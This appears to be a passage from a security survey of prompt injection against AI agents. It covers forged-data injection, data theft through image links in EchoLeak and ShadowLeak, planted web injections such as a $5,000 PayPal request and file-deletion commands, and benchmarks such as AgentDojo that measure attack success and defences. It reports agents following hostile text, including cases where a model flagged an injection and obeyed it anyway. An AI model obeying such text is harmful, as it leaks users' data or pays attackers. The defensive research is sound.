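If the attacker replaces the goal, the agent stops working on the invoices and pursues the attacker's task. This gives the attacker more control, but unpaid invoices may alert the clerk. The bank-details attack avoids this risk because the agent returns to its assigned work.

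Gradual drift happens over many turns. A supplier might begin with harmless requests that the agent properly grants, then ask for slightly more each time, so that each request looks like a small extension of earlier ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes an agent's early interactions could prepare it to accept a later escalation, but they tested only honest histories, which made agents more careful. After a series of legitimate requests, the rate at which agents carried out a request beyond their authority fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. Agents evidently use past requests to judge what they may do, so a history written by an attacker could be dangerous.

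An injection can also outlast the task in which it arrived, as in the planted-note attack. The context window is normally cleared between tasks, so the attack works only if the agent chooses to save the attacker's claim and the software retrieves it during a later task where it matters. The company would then have to find and remove both the note and the email.

An attack can persist without being stored in an agent's memory if the hostile text stays in a shared source. *AgentCanary* (2026) observes that an attacker who poisons a web page or document once can affect every agent that later reads it. Removing the text protects agents that read the source afterward, but notes that other agents have already made from it can still affect what they do.

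### Agent Data Injection

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data. In an email, for example, the mail system supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body. The mail tool returns both to the model as a single piece of text, separated by field names and punctuation. An attacker can write a body that looks like the start of another email from a different sender, and the model may then read the one email as two.

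Suppose the clerk tells the accounts-payable agent to accept a change of bank account only if the finance director confirms it. The attacker sends an email containing what looks like a second email, in which the director confirms the new account. The agent follows the clerk's rule but mistakes the fake email for a real confirmation, so it pays the attacker. The usual checks for forged sender addresses would not catch this, because the actual email comes from the attacker's own address and the model misreads part of its text as a message from the director.

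Choi and colleagues formalize the difference from instruction injection. In a simplified version of their notation, M stands for the model's output, I for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, which is always part of U.

- Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)
- Agent Data Injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

Instruction injection makes the model behave almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions, while Agent Data Injection makes it behave as if the text were trustworthy data. In the second case, the model continues with the user's task but uses false information.

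Choi and colleagues first tested six models outside an agent. In 157 test cases, they gave the models emails, calendar entries, web pages and other records, and asked questions such as who had sent a message. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's false data. Most of the records were in JSON, a common format for structured data.

| Model | Attack success, JSON records | Attack success, web pages |
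|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models correctly answered 81.2–84.8% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the web-page questions, so a general inability to read the records was not the main cause of their failures under attack.

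An attacker who targets a database has to reproduce its syntax exactly, but imperfect imitations also worked on the models, which makes the input hard to clean. When the researchers removed a wide range of punctuation from untrusted fields, attack success on JSON records fell to 3.0% or less, but accuracy on harmless records fell to 67.9–72.3%. The same punctuation occurs in legitimate content such as web addresses and file paths, so removing it damaged those records too.

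The researchers then tested a complete agent running on GPT-5.2. They used 96 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for testing injection attacks, and added 108 data injection attacks. AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against the agent with no added defence, while the data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time. The researchers attribute the low success rate of the instruction injections to GPT-5.2's training to resist injected instructions.

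| Added defence | What it does | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading untrusted content | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds unpredictable characters to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
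| CaMeL, no policy | Has a separate model without tools read untrusted content | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls according to a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks less direct influences of untrusted data | 0.0% |

The screening and alignment checks made little difference. Planning ahead also helped only slightly, because a plan such as "look up the approved account, then pay the invoice" remains correct even if the agent reads the wrong account number. Similarly, a separate reading model can't issue a payment itself, but it can pass a false number to the model that does.

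Strict data tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 86.5% without added defences. Randomised field names and Progent kept task completion at 83.3% and 81.4%, but let more than a fifth of the attacks through. The normal version of CaMeL might do better than its figure suggests, because the researchers found a bug that had made it lose track of some untrusted data.

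The defence results show that a model can resist a standard set of injected instructions almost completely and still be easy to mislead with forged data. However, the gap between 0.2% and 49.1% does not establish that data injection is inherently hundreds of times more effective. The instruction attacks came from a public benchmark that developers have had time to prepare for, while Choi and colleagues wrote the data attacks for this study and assumed that the attacker knew the format of the agent's data. The defence results also come from a single model.

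The attacks also worked outside the simulation, on several commercial coding, browsing and email assistants. When the researchers asked two email assistants who had sent a message, both named the forged sender. The coding assistants asked for approval before running commands, but their explanations repeated the false information. A clerk asked to approve a payment "confirmed by the finance director" would likewise be shown false information, unless the approval screen took the sender's name directly from the mail system.

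### Whether LLM01 and ASI01 cover forged data

Choi and colleagues classify Agent Data Injection as a form of indirect prompt injection. OWASP's definition of LLM01 also covers it, because that definition doesn't require the input to contain an instruction. A company that defines prompt injection more narrowly, as instructions hidden in data, would leave these attacks out of its tests.

Some false statements to an agent are better described as ordinary fraud than as prompt injection (LLM01). An invoice for goods that never arrived, for example, could deceive a clerk as easily as a model. Choi and colleagues draw a similar line for job applications. When an applicant invents work experience, a screening model reads it as the applicant's own claim, not as trusted data. The forged-approval attack, by contrast, exploits the way the model reads the record. A clerk looking at the email in a normal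 mail program would see the attacker's address at the top and the supposed second email in the body.

ASI01 fits less well. OWASP's definition includes deceptive tool outputs and poisoned data, which describe the forged approval well. But the agent keeps its goal, and the clerk would recognise the payment as an attempt at the assigned task. By that test, Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) fits better. The label affects what a company looks for. If it tests for goal hijacking only by checking whether the agent abandons its task, it will miss an agent that pays the right invoice to the attacker's account.

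## Disclosed flaws in business products and attacks seen in the wild

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly used injected text to make commercial AI products leak their users' data. People who aren't researchers also plant injections, mostly on web pages. Published accounts call both "real-world", so it matters in each case who carried out the attack and whether anyone lost anything.

### The lethal trifecta

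Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when a single agent has all of them:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, by any route that brings an attacker's text or images to the model
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data to the attacker

The accounts-payable agent has all three. It can look up every supplier's bank details, it reads email from anyone, and it can send email to any address.

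The third capability is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can send data out without an email tool. A web address can include extra text after the site's name, and the server that receives the request can log the whole address. If an agent can open a web page, load an image or show its user a link to click, an attacker may be able to make the agent put stolen data in the address, then read it from the server's log.

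Willison listed 14 products in which this kind of theft had worked, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Slack, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data left. A product fixed this way may follow injected instructions as readily as before, and it becomes vulnerable again if someone finds another route or a later feature adds one. Willison worried more about people who connect their own tools through MCP, since no single vendor controls the combination. He advised them to avoid combining the three capabilities.

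The trifecta describes only data theft. An attacker could trick the accounts-payable agent into paying the wrong account as long as the agent reads untrusted content and can make payments. The company could still lose money this way after removing the agent's access to other suppliers' records and its ability to send email.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best documented of these flaws. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

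1. The attacker sends an employee an email. It carries no malware, and the attacker needs no account at the company.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the context window. The researchers wrote their email to match questions on many workplace subjects, so the search could return it along with the company's own documents.
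3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context window and writes an answer containing an image, with that information in the image's web address.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, and the request delivers the information to the attacker's server.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email, so Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally.

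The employee's question also limited what the attacker could take. The attack could expose anything in the context window, including the earlier conversation, the documents Copilot had retrieved and the names of the user and the organisation, but the attacker couldn't browse the company's files at will. An employee who asked about holiday rules would probably have exposed much less than one who asked about a planned acquisition.

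Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the demonstration defeated all of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Stop hostile text from reaching the model | Did not flag the email |
| Link redaction | Remove outside links and images from Copilot's answers | Missed some of them |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from approved domains | Did not stop the request, which an approved Microsoft service relayed |
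| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer used | Left out the attacker's email |

Only the classifier was meant to recognise an injection. Link redaction and the content security policy were ordinary software controls on what data could leave the company. If either had worked completely, the data would have stayed inside even though the model had followed the email's instructions. As far as Aim's researchers knew, customers could not have prevented the attack by changing an administrator setting.

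Copilot also had no tool for sending email, according to Reddy and Gujral. Data could leave through the screen where the employee read the answer. A company that checked only the list of tools would have wrongly concluded that Copilot lacked the third part of the trifecta, the ability to send data out.

Ravia proposed the name "LLM scope violation" for the central step, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is a version of the confused deputy problem, because the sender of the email could not read the company's files but Copilot could. Ravia argues that a specific name would help developers build specific defences, much as programmers found better protection against one kind of memory error after distinguishing it from other kinds. He also explains that general classifiers struggle because injections vary hugely in topic,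 tone and language, and developers have few realistic examples to train on. Aim sells guardrails against scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

Microsoft began repairs by April 2025, fixed the service on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from content that comes from outside, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's sources in certain contexts. Excluding those messages makes Copilot somewhat less useful, because an employee may well want an answer based on a customer's email.

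*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores describe what an attacker could have done, and nobody is known to have suffered a loss. Microsoft reported no known exploitation, and Ravia writes that the company confirmed no customers were affected, though he doesn't describe how it checked. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence than a lack of complaints would be, because the company operates the service and could search its own records, while a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

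Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from a production system. The product was in wide use, but the attackers were researchers. The claim to be first also needs qualifying. Willison's (2025) blog entry *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, which shares its title with Ravia's report, describes the attack as an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. Ravia describes a narrower advance. He writes that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious resource or let the attacker extract only tightly restricted data. EchoLeak had neither limitation, so an employee could set it off with an ordinary question about work.

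### The same three conditions in other products

Researchers have since demonstrated similar thefts through quite different products.

| Case | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Mail, files and chats | Image request from the employee's browser |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Gmail inbox | Web request from the research agent's servers |
| GitHub MCP exploit | Public bug report | Private code | Proposed code change |
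| Antigravity | Web page | Credentials and code | Visit to a malicious site by the agent's browser |

ShadowLeak involved ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that gathers information from many sources, connected to a user's Gmail account. A researcher's email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the agent ran on the provider's servers, so the request might never appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its own computers. A company trying to detect ShadowLeak would have depended on OpenAI's records. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the data left through the employee's browser.

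ShadowLeak's discoverers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests, although they had prepared the attack and chosen the conditions themselves.

GitHub is a service where programmers store code, and its official MCP server lets an agent work there on a user's behalf. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. Researchers showed that an agent reading a hostile issue could fetch information from the user's private projects and reveal it in a pull request, which is a proposed change to code. Willison uses this example because one tool supplied all three parts of the trifecta. A filter that blocked unknown websites would not have stopped this attack, since the data did not have to leave GitHub. Many business systems have the same mixture of public and private areas. A customer-service agent may read a ticket from one customer, look up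 another's account and post a reply that the first customer can see.

In late 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack that stole data through Antigravity, Google's new programming tool. The attack used a web page that posed as a guide to integrating a piece of software. According to Willison, text on the page led Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the programmer's workspace, then use a second agent with a browser to send them to a malicious site. Unlike an email, which an attacker can send to a chosen victim, a web page works only if someone brings it to an agent. Posing as a guide helps the attacker, though, because the programmer may ask the agent to follow the page's instructions. The agent then has to distinguish the steps that set up the software from the ones that steal the credentials.

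By August 2026, demonstrations had become more formal. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint. Gibney ran ordinary and injected emails through a summariser and fixed the criteria for success in advance, so he could not later count a doubtful result as a hit. The injection took over every run, but the summariser had no protection, so the result is closer to a worst case than to how a commercial product would perform. The test also shows harm outside the trifecta, because an employee who relies on a false summary may make a bad decision even if no data leaves the company.

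### A scam page written for an AI reviewer

In December 2025, researchers found an injection that someone had apparently planted for profit. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve the page.

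Of the published cases, this one is the strongest evidence of criminal intent. The page was a working scam with a checkout, and the hidden text was aimed at getting its advertisement accepted. Unit 42 calls it the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but it observed only an attempt and writes that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad checker in use.

An ad checker's approval is worth money to a scammer even if the checker has no private data and no way to send anything out, which would make it safe by the trifecta test. The same is true of agents that screen job applicants, vet new suppliers or approve expense claims.

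### What people plant on web pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl's public web archive for October 2025, looking for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

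They added more from two services that scan internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites. An injection could have several purposes, so the categories below overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
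| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, site or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but most of it looks like self-defence by site owners. Going by the totals, at least 1,617 of the 2,042 sites appear under both disruption and protection of material. The main targets were crawlers and data scrapers, programs that copy web content in bulk. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had introduced 80.6% of the injections, while 1.8% came from comments and other user interactions. An outsider using someone else's site to attack visiting agents would be more likely to plant the text in a comment.

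Theft is a tiny part of the total. Of the 13 injections in the last category, nine sought the system prompt and four sought other secrets. Theft looks slightly more common when counted by site instead of by injection, at 10 sites out of 2,042, because an operator can repeat one line of text across thousands of pages. Even so, few people were attempting it where a crawler could see.

Injections aimed at business decisions are more common and more ordinary. On 85 sites, 502 injections demanded positive reviews, and on 23 sites, 48 promoted a job candidate. Employers also use injections to catch automated applicants, as in OWASP's hypothetical job advertisement. A purchasing agent that compares suppliers' websites is already likely to encounter text that businesses wrote to influence it and would describe as marketing.

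Google researchers found similar results with a different method. They searched Common Crawl snapshots for phrases common in prompt injections, used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally on its page, then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks (such as instructions to change an assistant's tone), guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to improve a site's ranking or keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

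Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and some commands that would delete the files on a user's computer. Most of these appeared to come from individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using them at scale.

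Both searches relied on Common Crawl, which doesn't cover most social media or anything behind a login. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and give the crawler a harmless page. Searching for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording, as well as the forged records that Choi and colleagues tested, which work without any instruction. The most important gap is private email, which the archive doesn't contain. Someone who wanted to steal from an accounts office would have little reason to publish the attack on a website when the company gives out the address of its invoice mailbox. The searches are therefore good evidence that attempted theft is scarce on the open web, but only weak evidence about targeted attacks on companies.

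### The reported 32% rise

Google repeated its search on several snapshots and reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The figure has since circulated widely as a sign that attacks are increasing rapidly.

The 32% rise in malicious injections is weak evidence on its own. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 injections to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Snapshots contain between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in size. The malicious category consists of theft and destruction, which Google describes as mostly unsophisticated experiments and pranks, so most of the rise could come from more people putting a deletion command on their personal site as a joke.

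The age of the existing injections also suggests that they built up gradually. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Where a copy existed, 77.3% of the pages already had an injection six months earlier, and 65.8% had one a year earlier. These figures don't give a growth rate either, because they leave out pages whose owners had removed an injection before October.

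Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, for reasons that don't depend on the 32%. Criminals had less reason to use injection when it was difficult and a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Agents can now do more, which makes them better targets, and attackers can use their own agents to prepare attacks with less effort. The forecast is plausible, but the scan provides no direct evidence for it.

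### Injections that ask for money

Security companies report a larger share of harmful injections than the web scans do. Among the injections in Unit 42's data, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to bypass content moderation. Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands in only 157 of their 15,387 injections, or about 1%, and on about 1% of the sites. The two groups may have categorized injections differently. Unit 42 also used its own security data, which probably contains a larger share of suspicious sites than a general web archive does.

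Unit 42 rates severity by what an injection tries to achieve, because defenders have limited ability to see which ones succeed, so a high rating is not evidence of damage. It gives its highest rating, critical, both to an instruction hidden on a website for an AI agent to delete its database and to a request for company contact details in the copyright notice of a personal site.

Four of the twelve cases that Unit 42 describes are attempts to make an agent spend money. One promotes a donation, one a pair of running shoes and one a paid software subscription. The fourth directs the agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Sewani's April 2026 report for Forcepoint, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, also includes the $5,000 request, found on one of the same sites, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice.

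Sewani describes the PayPal text as a weapon ready for immediate use because it specifies the amount, the account and each step. That description is fair if a browser agent has saved payment details, can pay without approval and follows instructions on the pages it visits. But the account is called "shiftypumpkin", also the name of one of the websites that Unit 42 lists. The word "shifty" in the name suggests a joke or an experiment more than a serious fraud, although the account's owner would still receive any money sent.

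Several other items on Sewani's list could be read in the same way. One injection requests an API key, a password that programs use, but it also mentions a "flag". In hacking competitions, the flag is the hidden text that players try to find, so the page may be a puzzle. Another makes the model write a poem about corn, and a third inserts the word "cows" into summaries. The code around a fourth is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label may be meant to mislead anyone who inspects the page, but it may be accurate. By his descriptions, three of the ten injections are meant to obtain money or secrets, one to delete files and one to send an agent to a site's administration page. The other five are meant to change an AI system's output or send its users elsewhere.

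Sewani also infers from wording shared across several sites that the people behind them have organised tools, but copying is a simpler explanation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected, including defensive ones, and the best-known phrases have appeared in news articles and jokes since 2022. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers both the Google and Forcepoint reports, neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

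Sewani writes that a real action follows in every case, but he documents only the web pages. He doesn't identify an agent that obeyed one of the ten injections or a person who lost money to one.

### How often models obey what is already out there

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 differently worded injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats. A reviewer read all 5,200 responses. An attack counted as successful if the model followed the injected text instead of summarising the page.

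| Group of models | Runs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) |
| Closed commercial models | 800 | 5 (0.6%) |

The injections succeeded in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. The success rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced pages to plain text (8.0% for small models) and 1.1% when they kept the HTML. Many site owners hide their injections from human readers, and the HTML contains signs of this that are lost in plain text. A developer who strips pages down to save money on processing may be removing information that helps the model recognise an injection.

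Some of the apparent resistance came from runs that failed to produce a summary and so could not obey an injection in the page. Errors ended 20.3% of runs with the HTML version, usually because the page was too long for the model, and 25.8% of runs with the complete server response.

These rates are for models summarising without tools, and many of the injections were meant only to produce a silly answer. The rates help explain why the many injections on the web, most of them crude, have produced so few known victims. They are much weaker evidence about an attacker who studies one company's agent and keeps revising the message. In six runs, the model warned that the page contained an injection but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

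## How attack success is measured, and what the test suites found

Khodayari and colleagues could tell whether an injection had worked by reading the model's summary of the page. An agent's written answer is less reliable, because the agent may pay the attacker without mentioning it in its final message. Researchers who test agents therefore give them a simulated mailbox or bank account and check what changed.

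### What a test needs

A test needs a legitimate task, a place where the attacker's text can enter, a goal for the attacker, and a check of the final state of the mailbox or account. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines these in four simulated environments, and many later studies have reused the suite.

| Environment | What the agent works with | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
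|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar and cloud files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages and files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Hotels, restaurants, flights and car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Transactions and statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The suite pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay the December bill, which is in a text file. The attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

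1. The test software sets up the account and the files, and puts the attacker's text into the bill. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls it requires, so the software can place the attack in something the agent has to read.
2. The agent receives the user's request and calls the tool that reads files. The bill comes back with the attack inside it.
3. The agent chooses its next tool call. It may pay the bill, send money to the attacker, do both or do neither.
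4. When the agent stops, two short programs inspect the result. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task and the other checks whether it met the attacker's goal.

Debenedetti and colleagues used programs for the final check because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. Such judges also make mistakes when the injection doesn't fool them. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score attacks on an agent running on GPT-5, then compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's checks. The judge caught every real success, but only 29.4% of the attacks it counted as successful had worked. It scored the agent's first response for signs that the agent intended to comply, so it could count an attack as successful even if the agent then failed to carry out the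 action, such as sending an email.

### Attack success and utility

Debenedetti and colleagues defined three measures.

- **Attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- **Utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite the attack, and without side effects that serve the attacker.

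An agent can resist every attack in a test and still fail to complete its user's tasks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 3 Flash on 20 banking cases, in which no attack succeeded. The model completed all its tasks when there was no attack, but only 60% when there was one. That drop would be enough for a supplier who wanted to disrupt an accounts office rather than steal from it.

Researchers count utility under attack in different ways. By the definition above, a case cannot be both a successful attack and a completed task, so the two rates cannot add up to more than 100%. *Kairos* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 43.1% and a utility under attack of 83.3% for GPT-4.1 with no added defence on the banking cases. At least 26.4% of the cases must therefore appear in both figures, because the agent did what both the user and the attacker asked. This looser count is useful for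 finding attacks that a user would not notice, but the share of cases in which the agent completed the task and the attack failed can't exceed 56.9%.

### AgentDojo's first results

The original results are outdated because developers have replaced all the models, but they are still useful for learning how to read the measures. The attack success rates below are shares of the 629 test cases, with a margin of error of up to about four percentage points.

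| Model (2024) | Utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when they try to follow the injected instructions. Command R+ completed only a quarter of its users' tasks, so its 1.0% attack success rate is weak evidence that it could tell an attacker's instructions from a user's. Claude 3 Opus is better evidence of real resistance, because it was nearly as capable as GPT-4o but attacks succeeded against it about a quarter as often.

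The averages also hide large differences between environments. In the Slack environment, 92% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, perhaps because attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned. GPT-4o would have scored worse on a suite with more Slack cases.

### Attempts, scenarios and unfinished attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues compared four generic wordings of the attack on GPT-4o. The wording they used for their main results succeeded in 47.7% of cases, and the other three succeeded in 3.7% to 5.7%. An attempt with a randomly chosen wording therefore succeeds 15.6% of the time, while an attacker who can try all four succeeds with at least one of them in 57.6% of cases.

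Measured attack success also depends on how much of the attacker's task the agent has to finish. One goal in AgentDojo's travel environment is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, and AgentDojo counts those runs as failed attacks. A company would probably still consider an attack successful if the agent had emailed a customer's details to a stranger.

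*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* explains that WASP (2025), a test suite for agents that browse the web, records partial progress separately from completion of the attacker's goal. But *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86% without stating whether the agents finished the attacker's task or only began it. An agent that finished the task in 86% of attacks would be too dangerous for business use. If the agents only began it, the immediate danger is smaller, though a more capable model might finish it.

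*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), introduced shortly before AgentDojo, tests a narrower part of the attack. It gives the model one tool result that already contains an injection and checks what the model does next. The agent doesn't have to find the hostile content or plan a task around it, which makes tests simple to produce. The suite has 1,054 cases, with 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, which include harmful actions and theft of private data. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time against an agent using GPT-4, and more forceful wording in the injection nearly doubled that rate.

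Agent Security Bench (2024) is broader, comparing many classes of attack and defence across several types of agent, with more than one measure of security. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent both test isolated steps. User tasks in those two suites take one step on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. A one-step test can show whether the model follows an injected instruction, but not whether it would complete a theft that takes many steps.

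### Scores from 2026

AgentDojo's public attack rarely works on newer models. *GRAD* (2026) reports one success in 70 attack runs against DeepSeek Flash with no defence. Its tests also confirmed that the attack reached the agent in every run. Without that check, an agent that never opens the hostile file would look as secure as one that reads it and ignores the instructions. The 70 runs cover only 35 user tasks, so they are not 70 independent tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a success rate below 10% for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also with no defence.

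A low score may apply only to the route the researchers tested. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks and added a tool that the attacker controlled. They put the same text in either the tool's result or its description, and changed nothing else. The table gives the average attack success across AgentDojo's four environments for three of the models.

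| Model | Attack in the tool result | Attack in the tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 ranks first and GPT-4.1 last when attacks are in tool results, but GPT-4.1 does better than the other two when attacks are in tool descriptions. Among all 13 models, 35 of the 78 pairs changed order when the attack moved between tool results and tool descriptions. GPT-5.4's score of zero comes from 403 cases, so it is not due to a small sample.

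These are the most extreme results in the study. For the median model, testing only tool results understated the worse of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points. Attacking through a tool's description also requires control of that description, which a supplier who can only send email doesn't have. A company that writes all its own tools could reasonably give the left-hand column more weight, but one that connects its agent to other companies' MCP servers needs both columns. Sakib and colleagues used one main family of attack text, so other text might produce yet another ranking.

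Small samples account for some of the disagreement between studies. *aiAuthZ* reports no successful attacks on Gemini 3 Flash in 20 banking cases, while Sakib and colleagues found a 5.6% success rate in 144 banking cases with the attack in the tool result. If the true rate were 5.6% in both tests, a sample of 20 would contain no successes about 32% of the time.

The user's own request also affects attack success. *AutoDojo* groups AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves for the agent to decide. On banking tasks with no defence, its generated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user left the action open, 23.2% of those in between, and 13.9% where the user specified everything. The groups are small, but the order makes sense. If a clerk writes "pay invoice 2041 to the account on file", a request for a second payment stands out. If the clerk writes "deal with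 the new invoices", which is probably closer to how people want to use an agent, the agent has no such basis for refusing.

### Suites closer to business work

AgentDojo's tasks are simpler than most office work. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds while working. The simulated emails and files also contain few legitimate instructions. An agent could therefore do well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction in a tool result, then fail at work because it ignored a login instruction on a checkout page.

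AgentDyn, their replacement, has 60 user tasks and 560 test cases in shopping, software development and daily life. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average and involve about three applications. Every task requires the agent to replan as it works and to follow at least one helpful instruction it encounters. A low attack success rate combined with high utility is therefore stronger evidence of a good defence, because an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish the tasks. By default, though, AgentDyn uses the same generic attack as AgentDojo, so only the tasks are more realistic, and the attacker is no more skilled.

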